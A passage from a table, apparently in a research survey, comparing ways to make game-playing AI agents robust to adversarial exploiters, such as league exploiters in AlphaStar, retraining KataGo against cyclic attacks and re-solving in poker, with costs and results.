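| Larger population | Attackers needed almost twice as much training in Laser Tag | 81 times as much training | Yes, and new attackers eventually won |
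| Evolving against past winners | One Core War program beat or tied 84.5% of human programs | Many rounds of search | Yes, but none had adapted to it |
| Regret-guided starts | MADRID mapped TiZero's failures across the pitch | Misses failures that the reference policies share | Partly, mainly on new maps and positions |
| Regularised self-play | Ataraxos beat the leading Stratego player 15–1, with 4 draws | Under $8,000 for Ataraxos | Yes, people who could study the program |
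| Opponent modelling | About half of AlphaExploitem's winnings in Leduc | Needs time to learn, and opponents can deceive it | Yes, but they resembled the training opponents |
| League exploiters | AlphaStar's test rating rose from 1,540 to 1,824 | Training many extra agents | Yes, held-out human strategies |
| Retraining on known attacks | KataGo stopped losing to the original cyclic attack | Someone must find each attack first | Yes, and new attackers still won |
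| Re-solving during play | Removed most of the extra exploitability from an unexpected poker bet | Computation during the game | Yes, every possible opponent in a shortened game |
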